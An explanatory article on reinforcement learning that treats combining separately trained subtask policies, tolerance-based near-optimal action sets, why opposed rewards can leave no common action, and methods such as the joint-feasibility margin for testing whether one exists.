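# Incompatible subtask policies and empty joint action sets in reinforcement learning

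## Policies, value functions and the set of acceptable actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns to act by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical score for what just happened. Over many attempts, it moves towards the behaviour that earns the highest total score.

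Most useful agents have several goals at once. A warehouse robot, for example, has to reach a shelf and avoid hitting anything on the way. Its designer can train it on a single score that covers both goals, or treat each goal as a *subtask* with its own score, train a separate policy for each, and combine the trained parts afterwards. Training separately can save a lot of work, but the parts may favour opposite behaviour. If the designer then requires every action to be nearly the best one for each subtask, there may be no such action.

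### States, actions, rewards and values

A *state* describes the agent's situation, such as a robot's position and speed. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state. A *reward* is the number the agent receives after acting, and the designer expresses a goal through the reward function, the rule that sets this number. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Such a system is a Markov decision process. A *policy* is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action.

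Since rewards arrive one after another, the agent needs a way of adding them up. The usual method shrinks each later reward by one more factor of γ, the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, shows the effect in a column of five cells. The agent can move up or down, the top and bottom cells end the run, and the only reward is 1 for entering the bottom cell. The middle cell is two steps from this goal. With γ = 0, up and down are both worth nothing there because only the immediate reward counts. With γ = 1, both are worth 1 because delay does not reduce the reward's value, and the agent can go up first and still reach the goal. The values distinguish the two actions only when γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, for example, going down is worth 0.9, while going up first and then back down is worth 0.9³, or about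 0.73.

Those numbers are values of a *Q-function*, the central object in everything that follows. For a policy π it is

Q_π(s, a) is the expected total of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … when the agent starts in state s, takes action a, and follows policy π from then on.

The subscript π denotes the policy the agent follows after its first action. A Q-value is a forecast of the result of that action and everything the agent does afterwards, so the same action in the same state can have different values under different policies. In Murphy's column, going down from the middle cell is worth 0.9 if the agent then goes down again, and 0 if it then follows a policy that always goes up.

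The best achievable Q-values satisfy an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · expected value of max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and a′ runs over the actions available there. Q-learning, a standard training method, uses the equation directly after every step, moving the stored value of the action taken slightly towards the reward just received plus γ times the best stored value in the new state.

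The *greedy action* in a state is the one with the highest Q-value. An agent that has the best achievable Q-values and always takes the greedy action gets the highest expected total from any starting state. Training on only one subtask's reward produces a *greedy subtask policy*, which takes the best action for that subtask and ignores the others. Taking the maximum in Bellman's equation then assumes that the agent will keep choosing this subtask's best action at every later step, which is true if the agent has one task but often false if it has two.

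### Why designers train subtasks separately

One reason is that the reward is hard to write, because a single number has to encode everything the designer cares about in the right proportions. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the main obstacles to using reinforcement learning on complex tasks. It is easy to write a penalty for touching an obstacle or a reward for getting closer to a goal, but harder to write one formula that does both.

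Reuse is the other big attraction. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, consider a robot that may have to optimize any subset of K reward functions at once. The number of subsets grows exponentially with K. Ten subtasks give 1,023 possible combinations, each of which would need its own training run from scratch, whereas training the subtasks separately takes ten runs. Their example is a pick-and-place job, which splits into reaching an x-coordinate, reaching a y-coordinate and avoiding certain obstacles. They also trained a physical robot arm to stack Lego blocks in under two hours, then combined learned policies so that the arm stacked blocks while avoiding a tower of other blocks. Combining policies without new trials is very useful on real hardware, where every trial takes time and wears out parts.

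van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, in *Improving Scalability of Reinforcement Learning by Separation of Concerns*, give much the same grounds for splitting one task among several agents: each can specialise, and a trained one can move to a new job.

The drawback of training subtask policies separately is that none of them takes the others into account. *Towards Task-Prioritized Policy Composition* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical case, in which the obstacle-avoidance policy is trained without a goal to reach and the goal policy is trained without obstacles. When both apply, the *arbiter* has to reconcile them. This is the part of the agent that receives the subtasks' Q-functions and picks the one action the agent executes.

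The arrangement goes back at least to Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Each subagent has its own reward function, runs its own learning process and sends the arbiter a Q-value for each possible action. The arbiter adds the values up and takes the action with the largest sum, which is one of several possible rules. The choice to send Q-values is more basic than the choice of rule. If each subagent only recommended an action, the arbiter would not have the scores of the other actions, and a compromise is usually found among those.

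### Which actions are good enough

An arbiter that has the scores can ask which actions come close to the best for a given subtask. "Close" needs a number, the *tolerance* ε_i: how far below subtask i's best Q-value an action may fall and still count as acceptable. The *near-optimal action set* of subtask i in state s is then

A_i(s) = all actions a with max_a′ Q_i(s, a′) − Q_i(s, a) ≤ ε_i.

Rietz and colleagues call this set the action indifference space, because it makes little difference to the subtask which of these actions the agent takes. Their 2022 paper starts from a stricter version with no tolerance, which admits only actions whose expected return is at least as high as the policy's own. The strict version works in open space, where nearly every direction is equally safe. Right next to an obstacle, it shrinks to a single action and leaves other subtasks no choice, so they allow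 some loss of return.

Under this formula, the set for a single subtask with a best action is never empty, because that action has a shortfall of zero. Raising the tolerance can add actions but never remove any. The set depends only on differences between Q-values, so adding 100 to all of a subtask's values doesn't change it. Multiplying them all by 100 makes the same tolerance a hundred times stricter, so a tolerance of 0.2 can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the Q-function.

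When several subtasks act as constraints, an action has to lie in all of their sets. With n subtasks, Rietz and colleagues let the first n − 1 constrain and leave the last one free to pick. The *joint action set* is the intersection

A(s) = A₁(s) ∩ A₂(s) ∩ … ∩ A_{n−1}(s),

and the arbiter looks inside it for the action with the highest Q_n. The last subtask needs no set of its own because nothing below it is waiting for room. (The numbering also expresses a priority order, in which a lower subtask may not worsen a higher one beyond its tolerance.)

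This test checks each state separately, as a substitute for a condition on the whole run. The designer wants the final policy's total return on each constraining subtask to stay within ε_i of the best possible. According to the 2023 paper, computing the set of all policies that meet this condition is impractical, so the test is applied to single states instead.

An agent can choose an acceptable action at every step and still never collect the reward. In the earlier column of cells, with γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.2, going up from the middle cell has a value about 0.17 lower than going down, so both actions are acceptable. One cell higher, going down is the best action. An agent could therefore move back and forth between these two cells forever.

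### Soft Q-learning

Ordinary training is a poor way to find near-optimal actions, because its aim is one best action per state and it has no reason to keep the second best. Soft Q-learning, which Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, introduced, changes the objective. The agent maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly its policy spreads probability over the actions. The policy that does best on this combined objective has a simple form:

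π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / α)

The number α sets the weight of the bonus. As α goes to zero, the policy approaches the ordinary greedy choice. Rietz and colleagues leave α out, since rescaling the rewards has the same effect, and write the policy as proportional to exp Q.

Two actions with nearly equal values thus get nearly equal probability, and a bad action gets almost none. Murphy tabulates the same exponential rule for pairs of actions. Values of 4.9 and 5.1 give probabilities of 45 and 55 per cent, while values of 1 and 9 give practically 0 and 100. Because the rule is exponential, with α = 1 any action whose value is within the tolerance ε of the best has at least e^−ε times the best action's probability, or about 82 per cent of it when ε = 0.2.

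The entropy bonus covers future steps as well as the present one, so a soft Q-value is somewhat higher for an action that leads to states with several good options. According to the 2017 paper, policies trained with this bonus "try to learn all of the ways of performing the task". Learning these alternatives is useful for an agent that will later have to accommodate other subtasks.

Soft policies also help when actions are continuous, as with a robot arm's motor commands, because an arbiter cannot list them all. Rietz and colleagues ran one experiment on a simulated arm with a nine-dimensional action space. They draw candidate actions from the subtasks' soft policies, which often produce near-optimal actions, and discard those outside the joint action set. The combined policy then has probability zero outside the joint set and is proportional to exp Q_n inside it.

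### Three ways past an obstacle

Suppose a robot stands in front of an obstacle with a goal on the far side, as in the navigation tasks of both Rietz papers. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses three actions and invented Q-values. Avoiding the obstacle is the constraining subtask, and reaching the goal is the last subtask.

| Action | Avoidance Q-value | Shortfall from the best | Goal Q-value |
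|---|---|---|---|
| Back off | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Go around | −0.1 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Go through | −10 | 10 | 8 |

The greedy avoidance policy backs off, while the greedy goal policy drives straight through. An arbiter that receives only these two recommendations gets no information about going around, even though going around achieves nearly the maximum value for the avoidance subtask and most of the maximum value for the goal subtask.

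If the avoidance tolerance is 0.2, backing off and going around are in the near-optimal set, with shortfalls of 0 and 0.1, and going through is not. Because there is only one constraining subtask, this set is also the joint action set. Backing off has a goal value of 1 and going around has a goal value of 6, so the robot goes around.

With zero tolerance, backing off is the only acceptable action, so the robot retreats however attractive the goal is. Any tolerance from 0.1 up to just under 10 gives the same two acceptable actions and the same choice. At 10, driving into the obstacle also becomes acceptable, and the robot does so because that action's value of 8 is higher than 6. A wide gap like this makes a tolerance easy to choose, but learned Q-functions may not have one.

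A soft avoidance policy with α = 1 would have a 52.5 per cent chance of backing off, a 47.5 per cent chance of going around and about a one in 42,000 chance of going through. The trained policy therefore already gives the compromise, going around, almost the same probability as the most likely action. If the arbiter also applies the soft rule to the goal values inside the joint set, the robot has a 99.3 per cent chance of going around and a 0.7 per cent chance of backing off.

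The agent has an acceptable action here because only one subtask constrains its choice. A conflict can arise if a third subtask, such as saving battery power, is added and the goal also becomes a constraint. With a goal tolerance of 2, going around is the only action that satisfies both the goal and avoidance constraints. With a goal tolerance of 1, the goal's near-optimal set contains only going through, which avoidance rules out, so the joint action set is empty.

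## Why opposed rewards leave no common action

In the last example, the joint action set was empty because of the specific numbers used, and a slightly larger goal tolerance would have let the robot go around the obstacle. The conflict is more fundamental when one subtask's reward function is the negative of another's. An action that increases one subtask's reward then reduces the other's by the same amount, and simple arithmetic gives the tolerances needed for a common action.

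### Left, right and up

Rietz and colleagues discuss a pair of opposed rewards in an appendix to their 2023 paper. Their agent has three subtasks: r₁ rewards moving left, r₂ = −r₁ rewards moving right, and r₃ rewards moving up. If a policy is trained separately for each subtask, the first Q-function gives high values to leftward actions and the second to rightward ones. The two sets of near-optimal actions lie at opposite ends of the action space, so their intersection can be empty.

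The joint action set is empty only when the third subtask is included, even though moving up conflicts with neither left nor right. With only r₁ and r₂, r₂ would rank last and impose no constraint. The joint action set would then be A₁(s), which is never empty, and the agent would choose the action in it that is best for r₂. For example, if horizontal speed runs from −1 (fully left) to 1 (fully right), r₁ is the leftward speed, and ε₁ = 0.2, the agent moves left at speed 0.8 instead of 1. In their 2022 paper, Rietz and colleagues made the same point by showing that even a lower-priority Q-function that maximises −r₁ could not make the agent violate the higher-priority subtask's constraint.

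Adding r₃ at the bottom of the ranking turns r₂ into a constraint. If r₂'s tolerance is also 0.2, it allows only speeds from 0.8 to 1, while r₁ allows only speeds from −1 to −0.8, so no speed satisfies both. The problem is feasible if the designer instead ranks the same subtasks left, up, right, and the agent controls its horizontal and vertical speeds separately. The agent then moves up and to the left, and r₂ only selects among the actions that the other two allow.

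Rietz and colleagues argue this case without testing it in an experiment. Their experiments with three subtasks combine avoiding obstacles with reaching two areas of a square, one at the top and one on the right side. These areas overlap in the top right corner, so an agent can reach both at once.

### A single step

Take one decision with no later rewards, so that Q-values equal immediate rewards. The action a is a horizontal speed between −1 and 1, with r₁ = −a and r₂ = a. The highest possible value of each reward is 1. Action a therefore falls short of the best by 1 + a for subtask 1 and by 1 − a for subtask 2, which gives the sets

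A₁ = all a ≤ ε₁ − 1

A₂ = all a ≥ 1 − ε₂

An action can belong to both only if 1 − ε₂ is no larger than ε₁ − 1, or in other words if

ε₁ + ε₂ ≥ 2.

| ε₁ | ε₂ | Acceptable to subtask 1 | Acceptable to subtask 2 | Common actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −1 to −0.8 | 0.8 to 1 | none |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −1 to −0.1 | 0.1 to 1 | none |
| 1 | 1 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 to −0.5 | −0.5 to 1 | −0.5 |
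| 1.2 | 1.2 | −1 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

The two shortfalls add up to 2, the full range of the reward, for every action, because reducing one shortfall increases the other by the same amount. Tolerances of 1 each, half the range, leave only standing still, which earns nothing for either subtask. Tolerances of 0.5 and 1.5 leave only moving left at half speed, so the designer has in effect settled the conflict by choosing the numbers. A tolerance of 2 allows every action, including the subtask's worst.

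The condition on the sum is enough here because speed varies continuously, so the agent can split the total loss between the subtasks in any proportion. If the agent can only go fully left or fully right, one subtask has a loss of 0 and the other a loss of 2. Tolerances of 1 each still add up to 2, but neither action keeps both losses within tolerance. A common action then exists only if at least one tolerance is 2 or more.

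### Many steps

Most agents make a long series of decisions, and their Q-values include everything that follows. The calculation carries over to ordinary Q-functions, each trained on its own reward alone. Let V₁*(s) be the highest expected discounted total of r₁ that the agent can achieve from state s, and V₂*(s) the highest total of r₂. Because r₂ = −r₁, the best total of r₂ is the worst total of r₁ with its sign reversed. The sum

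W(s) = V₁*(s) + V₂*(s)

is therefore the span between the best and the worst achievable r₁ return from s. Bellman's equation, with E for the expected value over next states s′, gives

Q₁(s, a) = r₁(s, a) + γE[V₁*(s′)]

Q₂(s, a) = −r₁(s, a) + γE[V₂*(s′)]

The immediate rewards cancel when these are added, which leaves γE[W(s′)]. The best Q-values in state s are V₁*(s) and V₂*(s), and they add up to W(s). Subtracting one sum from the other gives the two subtasks' combined loss from action a:

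loss₁ + loss₂ = W(s) − γE[W(s′)]

For a common action, the first loss must be at most ε₁ and the second at most ε₂. The joint action set is therefore empty unless some action satisfies

W(s) − γE[W(s′)] ≤ ε₁ + ε₂.

This is a calculation from the definitions, not a published theorem. The condition is necessary but not always sufficient, because an action can meet it and still put too much of the loss on one subtask, as going fully left or fully right does.

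We can check this with the left-right agent on an endless line. With γ = 0.9, moving left forever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and moving right forever earns −10. The span W is 20 in every state, so the combined loss is 20 − 0.9 × 20 = 2, exactly as in the single-step case. A longer future doesn't change the threshold because the span is the same after every step, so each action settles only one step's worth of reward.

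The total reward lost by allowing a tolerance depends on later actions. With tolerances of 1, standing still is acceptable for both subtasks in every state, but an agent that always stands still earns a total of 0 on each, 10 below the best. Each greedy Q-function underestimates this loss because it is calculated as if its own policy will choose all later actions. Russell and Zimdars called this error the illusion of control.

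Soft Q-functions give the same threshold on this line because their entropy bonus adds the same constant to every action's value, which leaves the shortfalls unchanged. Elsewhere, the bonus can differ between actions. The losses still follow from the Q-values, but W is then no longer exactly the span of r₁.

### States where opposed rewards agree

If the discounted span after an action equals the present span, the combined loss is zero. Neither loss can be negative, so both are zero, and the action is optimal for both subtasks even though their rewards are exact opposites.

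For example, a corridor can end in a fork with a left door and a right door, either of which ends the run. Reward r₁ is 1 for the left door, −1 for the right door and 0 for everything else. Reward r₂ is −r₁, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The span is 2 at the fork and 1.8 one cell earlier, where the door rewards are discounted by one more step.

| Position and action | Loss to subtask 1 | Loss to subtask 2 | Combined loss |
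|---|---|---|---|
| One cell before the fork, go forward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At the fork, take the left door | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| At the fork, take the right door | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| At the fork, wait | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| At the fork, step back | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

In the corridor, going forward has the highest value for both subtasks, so it is a common action even with zero tolerance. The subtasks first conflict at the fork, where the joint action set is empty if both tolerances are below 0.1. If both are exactly 0.1, waiting is the only common action, so the agent waits forever and receives no reward. Each greedy Q-function gives waiting a value close to that of the best action because it is calculated as if the agent will go through that subtask's door next.

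*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar local conflict between trained policies. The agent moves diagonally on an eight-by-eight grid, and in one pair of tasks the two policies are compatible in many states but differ sharply in the bottom left corner, where their rewards do not overlap. A designer who checks only a few states in the middle of the grid could easily miss the conflict.

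### Rewards that only partly oppose each other

Few designers would write down a reward and its exact negative. More often, two rewards pull in opposite directions without cancelling completely. The same derivation then leaves one more term:

loss₁ + loss₂ = W(s) − [r₁(s, a) + r₂(s, a)] − γE[W(s′)]

Here W is the sum of the two best achievable totals. Any net reward an action earns across the two subtasks reduces the combined loss.

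Suppose that r₁ gives 1 for a full step left, r₂ gives 1 for a full step right, and neither is ever negative. With γ = 0.9, each best total is 10 and W is 20. A step left has a combined loss of 20 − 1 − 18 = 1, all of it to subtask 2. If the agent stands still, each subtask loses 1, for a combined loss of 2. Standing still was an available compromise when the rewards were exact opposites, but here it is the worst choice. If the agent can only step left, step right or stand still, it has no common action until one of the tolerances reaches 1.

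Hunt and colleagues also tested a left-right pair of this kind and classed it as incompatible. They call two subtasks compatible if some available actions are likely under both policies. For example, left and up are compatible on their grid because one of the diagonal moves goes both left and up. For left and right, the best policy on the averaged reward resembled one of the two original policies, so committing to one side was a good strategy. If the two rewards were exact opposites, their average would be zero everywhere and the agent would gain nothing by committing.

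Two policies can overlap even when no action is within tolerance for both subtasks. In their 2018 paper, Haarnoja and colleagues measure overlap by the Rényi divergence, which grows as two probability distributions become less alike. Deterministic policies have infinite divergence unless they are identical, while soft policies have much lower values. In the single-step example, the soft policies with entropy weight α = 1 are proportional to exp(−a) and exp(a), and their divergence of order ½ is only about 0.32. Each policy gives its worst action about 14 per cent of the probability density of its best. The policies therefore overlap everywhere, but with tolerances of 0.2 the joint action set is still empty. Lowering α to 0.1 raises the divergence to about 14 but does not change the set, which depends only on Q-values and tolerances.

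A newer measure has a similar limit. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (Zhang, Xiong and Zhang, 2026) defines an "objective conflict coefficient" for a small set of basis policies, whose mixtures reproduce the best behaviour for any weighting of the objectives. The coefficient is the largest discrepancy between how often any one policy visits a state and takes a particular action there and the average over all the policies. It is 0 if the policies behave identically and at most K − 1 for K policies. Greedy left and right policies that start in the same state never take the same action there, so they reach the two-policy maximum of 1. Two policies that pass an obstacle on different sides would also reach 1, even if each subtask's Q-values were the same for both sides. A high coefficient is therefore a reason to look at the Q-values,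 but it doesn't show that a joint action set is empty.

Strong opposition also occurs in language models. Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, trained several specialists from one model with about 30 billion parameters and tested them on competition mathematics. One specialist was rewarded for checking its answers (verification) and another for avoiding unnecessary dead ends (efficiency). A second model scored both qualities from 0 to 1.

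| Model | Verification score | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.650 | 0.643 |
| Verification specialist | 0.790 | 0.561 |
| Efficiency specialist | 0.501 | 0.783 |

Each specialist did worse than the starting model on the other's measure. The efficiency specialist lost slightly more on verification than the verification specialist had gained. But the rewards are not exact opposites. Jang and colleagues averaged the specialists' parameters, with extra weight on correct reasoning, and one resulting model scored 0.656 on verification and 0.670 on efficiency. Both scores are higher than the starting model's, though the verification gain is only about 1.4 times the sampling error. These figures are averages over complete answers, so they don't show whether the model ever reached a point in its text where no next word was acceptable to both specialists.

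### What "ill-posed" means

Rietz and colleagues call a problem with such subtasks "inherently ill-posed" because no agent can behave optimally for both left and right at the same time. The formulas fail when the joint action set is empty, which this conflict alone does not guarantee. A delivery robot cannot minimise both its travel time and its battery use, but with generous tolerances it may still have plenty of acceptable actions.

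The combined policy has to assign probabilities that add up to 1. For an action in A(s), its formula is

π(a | s) = exp Q_n(s, a) / Z(s), where Z(s) = ∫ exp Q_n(s, a) da over A(s)

and every other action gets zero. The normaliser Z(s) scales the values so that the total is 1. If A(s) is empty, every action gets zero and Z(s) is zero as well. No scaling factor can make zeros add up to 1, so the formula specifies no policy at all in that state.

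The Q-values show the same failure. Rietz and colleagues write the combined Q-function as Q_n plus a term for each constraint, which is 0 for an acceptable action and −∞ for an unacceptable one. If the joint set is empty, every action has the value −∞, so the highest value no longer singles out an action. A software routine that draws candidate actions and discards the unacceptable ones would discard every candidate and never finish unless the number of tries were limited. A routine that picks the largest entry from a list of −∞ values may return the first one, and the agent would then carry out a forbidden action without an error message.

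When actions are continuous, a joint set can be too small even if it is not empty. With ε₁ = ε₂ = 1 in the single-step example, standing still is the only common action. A single point has no length, so the integral over it is zero and the policy still cannot be normalised. The tolerances must add up to more than 2. With 1.1 each, for instance, the agent can choose any speed from −0.1 to 0.1. If the agent has a finite list of actions, the integral becomes a sum and one common action is enough.

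Training runs into the same zero. Soft Q-learning within the joint action set repeatedly applies the update

Q(s, a) ← r_n(s, a) + γE[log ∫ exp Q(s′, a′) da′ over A(s′)]

If A(s′) is empty, the integral is zero and its logarithm is −∞. An action with any chance of leading to s′ then also has value −∞, however good its other outcomes are, so one empty set can affect earlier states too.

Rietz and colleagues give a theorem that these updates converge to the Q-values of the best combined policy. They adapt the proof from soft Q-learning, which shows that each update brings any two Q-functions closer. If two Q-functions differ by at most d for every state and action, the logarithms of their integrals also differ by at most d, and the discount factor then reduces this bound to γd. If the joint action set is empty, both logarithms are −∞ and their difference is undefined, so the proof fails.

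The original theorem, from the 2017 paper by Haarnoja and colleagues, assumes bounded Q-values and state values, which rules out −∞. Rietz and colleagues require |A| < ∞, where |A| is the size of the joint action set. An empty set has size zero and meets this condition, so the theorem as written includes the case in which its proof fails. The gap matters most for zero-shot combination, which uses the greedy Q-functions unchanged. In their full method, Rietz and colleagues retrain the subtasks in order of priority, and they argue that this keeps the joint set from being empty.

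### Maximising the sum instead

A designer can avoid infinities by training one agent on r₁ + r₂. This problem is well-defined because no action is forbidden and each one has a finite value. If the two rewards are exact opposites, their sum is always zero, so every policy is optimal. If r₃ is added, it is the entire reward, and the agent moves up as if the other two subtasks did not exist. Rietz and colleagues hold that subtasks cannot be incompatible for the algorithm, although the result may not be what the designer hoped for.

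A small difference in scale between the rewards can determine which way the agent goes. If r₂ gives 1.01 per unit of speed to the right and r₁ still gives 1 per unit to the left, the sum is 0.01a. The best policy is then to go right at full speed forever, which with γ = 0.9 gives subtask 1 its worst possible total, −10. If r₂ gives 0.99 instead, the best policy is to go left at full speed. A rounding choice in a reward function could therefore decide the direction even when the designer had no reason to prefer either one. Rietz and colleagues add that the discount factor and errors in the learned values can also decide the behaviour.

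In this comparison, a single agent trains on the sum of the rewards. Adding two separately trained Q-functions is a different calculation. When the rewards are exact opposites, the Q-functions sum to γE[W(s′)] rather than zero. At the fork, they sum to 1.8 for waiting and 0 for either door.

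## Testing whether a common action exists

An arbiter can detect an empty joint action set before it acts, because the set depends only on the constraining subtasks' tolerances and their Q-values in the current state. The test takes a few subtractions when the list of actions is short, but continuous actions require a search, which can miss a small set.

### Finite lists of actions

The *slack* of subtask i for action a is ε_i − loss_i(s, a), where the loss is how far the action's Q-value falls below the subtask's highest Q-value in state s. The action is acceptable for the subtask if this slack is zero or more. A common action must be acceptable for every constraining subtask, so it is enough to check that its smallest slack is zero or more.

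For the robot in front of the obstacle, with an avoidance tolerance of 0.2 and a goal tolerance of 1, the slacks are:

| Action | Avoidance slack | Goal slack | Smallest slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back off | 0.2 | −6 | −6 |
| Go around | 0.1 | −1 | −1 |
| Go through | −9.8 | 1 | −9.8 |

Every action's smallest slack is negative, so the joint action set is empty. Going around comes closest, and would be acceptable if the goal tolerance were 1 higher. When the arbiter can list the actions, there is little reason to use a more complex method. Five constraining subtasks and 1,000 actions, for example, require only 5,000 slacks.

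### The joint-feasibility margin

The best number in the last column summarises the whole state. Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, call it the joint-feasibility margin. They developed it for drones with limited acceleration that have to keep apart from each other but stay within radio range. Each requirement ℓ is a linear inequality on the acceleration u, of the form c_ℓ · u ≥ β_ℓ, and the margin is

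γ* = max over allowed u of min over ℓ of (c_ℓ · u − β_ℓ).

If the margin is zero or more, the acceleration that attains it meets every requirement. If it is negative, every allowed acceleration violates at least one. Yang and He do not apply the margin to Q-functions, but the same definition works for near-optimal sets:

m(s) = max_a min_i [ε_i − loss_i(s, a)]

If some action attains the maximum, the joint action set is non-empty exactly when m(s) ≥ 0. If m(s) is negative, |m(s)| is the smallest amount the designer would have to add to every tolerance to create a common action.

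For the left-right pair with tolerances of 0.5, the slacks at speed a are −0.5 − a and −0.5 + a. The smaller is −0.5 − |a|, which is largest at a = 0, so the margin is −0.5. Adding 0.5 to both tolerances raises the margin to zero and makes a = 0 the only common action. A continuous policy cannot use a single point, so it needs a margin above zero.

The margin has a dual form that identifies the constraints in conflict. It gives each constraint a weight w_i of zero or more, with weights that add up to 1, and looks for the weights that leave the agent worst off:

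m(s) = min_w max_a Σ_i w_i [ε_i − loss_i(s, a)]

If an action satisfies every constraint, its weighted average slack is at least zero for any weights. So no common action exists if some set of weights makes the average negative for every action. With weights w and 1 − w on left and right, the average is −0.5 + (1 − 2w)a. The agent's best choice of a raises this to −0.5 + |1 − 2w|. This is lowest when both weights are ½, where it is again −0.5. Both weights are positive, so both constraints contribute to the conflict. If the designer adds a constraint on upward speed with the same tolerance of 0.5, its weight is zero, because the agent controls upward speed separately and can satisfy the constraint without affecting the other two.

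Yang and He's simulations include a case of this kind, with one drone and two fixed radio stations. In the state the standard controller was about to enter, each range constraint alone had a margin of 0.148 to 0.343 m/s², but the joint margin was −0.189. The dual weights were between 0.498 and 0.502. Half a second earlier the joint margin had been 12.027, so a large joint margin in one state does not guarantee a positive one soon afterward.

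The size of the margin depends on the units. Multiplying one subtask's Q-values and its tolerance by 100 can change the margin and the weights, but not whether a common action exists.

The two formulas for m(s) agree if the allowed actions form a convex set and each loss is a convex function of the action. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, which a list of separate actions does not. Suppose the agent can only go fully left or fully right, and each of two subtasks has a tolerance of 1.2. Either action gives one subtask a loss of 2 and the other a loss of 0, so the margin is −0.8, but the dual formula gives 0.2. The dual value is the margin for an agent that may choose at random, since a coin flip gives each subtask an average loss of 1. With a finite list, a negative dual value still proves that there is no common action, while a positive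 one shows only that some random mixture keeps every subtask within its tolerance on average.

### Continuous actions

When the losses are convex, the arbiter can compute the margin by maximising a number t while requiring every slack to be at least t. *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2022) solves this problem for safety constraints on a robot's input. The problem is a linear program if the constraints and input limits are linear, and a convex program if the input limits are curved but convex. Solvers for both find the true maximum, so positive and negative results are both reliable up to numerical error.

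Neural-network Q-functions rarely have convex losses, so a local search may stop at an action that is better only than its neighbours. Any action it finds with no negative slack is a common action, but the set may not be empty even if the search finds none.

Some non-convex problems have exact tests. A robot can pass an obstacle on either side, so the set of safe inputs may be a union of several regions. Ramachandiran and Kalaimani (2026), in *Control-Aware Separating Hyperplanes for Control Barrier Functions in Planar Navigation*, consider a robot moving in a plane among polygonal obstacles. Each obstacle limits the safe inputs to a union of half-planes. With a four-sided robot and 16 four-sided obstacles, there can be ten half-planes per obstacle, so checking every choice of one half-plane per obstacle would mean testing 10¹⁶ combinations.

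They avoid this by looking for the safe input closest to the one the robot intended. In two dimensions, at most two constraint boundaries determine that input, so it must be the intended input itself, the nearest point on one boundary, or a point where two boundaries cross. In this example, that leaves fewer than 12,500 candidates. If none satisfies every constraint, no safe input exists under their conditions. The proof requires that the input have two dimensions and that the intended input be within the robot's limits, so it would not cover an arm with a nine-dimensional input.

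In general, the arbiter has to sample actions. Suppose an arm has nine action dimensions, as in the experiment by Rietz and colleagues, and the joint set covers half the range of each. The set then fills 1/512 of the action space, and 1,000 uniform draws will all miss it about 14 per cent of the time. If it covers a fifth of each range, it fills about one two-millionth of the space, and 1,000 draws will almost certainly miss it.

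Sampling actions from the subtasks' soft policies, as Rietz and colleagues do, helps when the policies overlap but can be worse than uniform sampling when the rewards are opposed. With tolerances of 1.1, the left-right pair accepts speeds from −0.1 to 0.1. A uniform draw falls in that interval one time in ten, but a draw from either soft policy with entropy weight α = 0.1 does so only about once in 9,400, because each policy concentrates on its own end of the range. A safer method mixes both kinds of draw and then adjusts the best candidates to raise their smallest slack.

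Sampling can also cause the opposite mistake, where the arbiter accepts an action outside the true set. To calculate a loss, the arbiter needs the subtask's best Q-value, which it also has to search for. If it misses the best action, every loss comes out too small.

### Why pairwise tests are not enough

Every pair of subtasks can have an action in common even when no action is acceptable to all of them. For example, three subtasks might accept the actions {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}. Testing subtasks two at a time would miss this conflict, although it lets a designer reuse the results when adding another subtask.

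Allowing random choices does not always help. Suppose one subtask requires the agent to choose action a with probability at least ½, and two others require the same for b and c. A coin flip can satisfy any two of them, but satisfying all three is impossible because the probabilities would add up to at least 1.5.

Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, give both examples in a different setting. Their controller decides whether a language model should ask for clarification, decline or assist, and it receives only part of the information about the situation. It must make the same choice in all states that produce the same input. The arithmetic is the same as here, but Li and Shen's sets belong to states that share one controller input, whereas here they belong to subtasks that share one state.

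In Li and Shen's version of the {a, b}, {b, c}, {a, c} example, an unacceptable choice has a loss of 1 and an acceptable one has a loss of 0. Choosing each option a third of the time gives an average loss of ⅓ in every state, and no other mixture has a smaller worst-case loss. The three states therefore have no common choice at any tolerance below ⅓, although every pair of states has one at zero tolerance. Li and Shen reproduced this conflict in a benchmark built for the purpose. They also looked for one in natural-language cases, but their candidate failed new checks. Pairwise tests can therefore miss a conflict, but there is little evidence on how often they do in trained systems.

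Pairwise checks are reliable in some cases. Li and Shen prove that every conflict includes a conflicting pair if each state has a single best option, every other option is at least ρ worse, and the tolerance is below ρ/2. In the example with probabilities of ½, ρ is 1 and the tolerance is ½, which is exactly ρ/2, so the example does not meet the last condition.

Helly's theorem, published in 1923, gives another condition. If every d + 1 sets in a finite collection of at least d + 1 convex sets in d dimensions have a point in common, then all the sets do. For a single continuous action such as horizontal speed, it is therefore enough to check that every pair of near-optimal sets overlaps, provided each set is an interval. In a plane, the designer has to test triples, because three convex sets can meet in pairs without having a point common to all three, as the sides of a triangle do.

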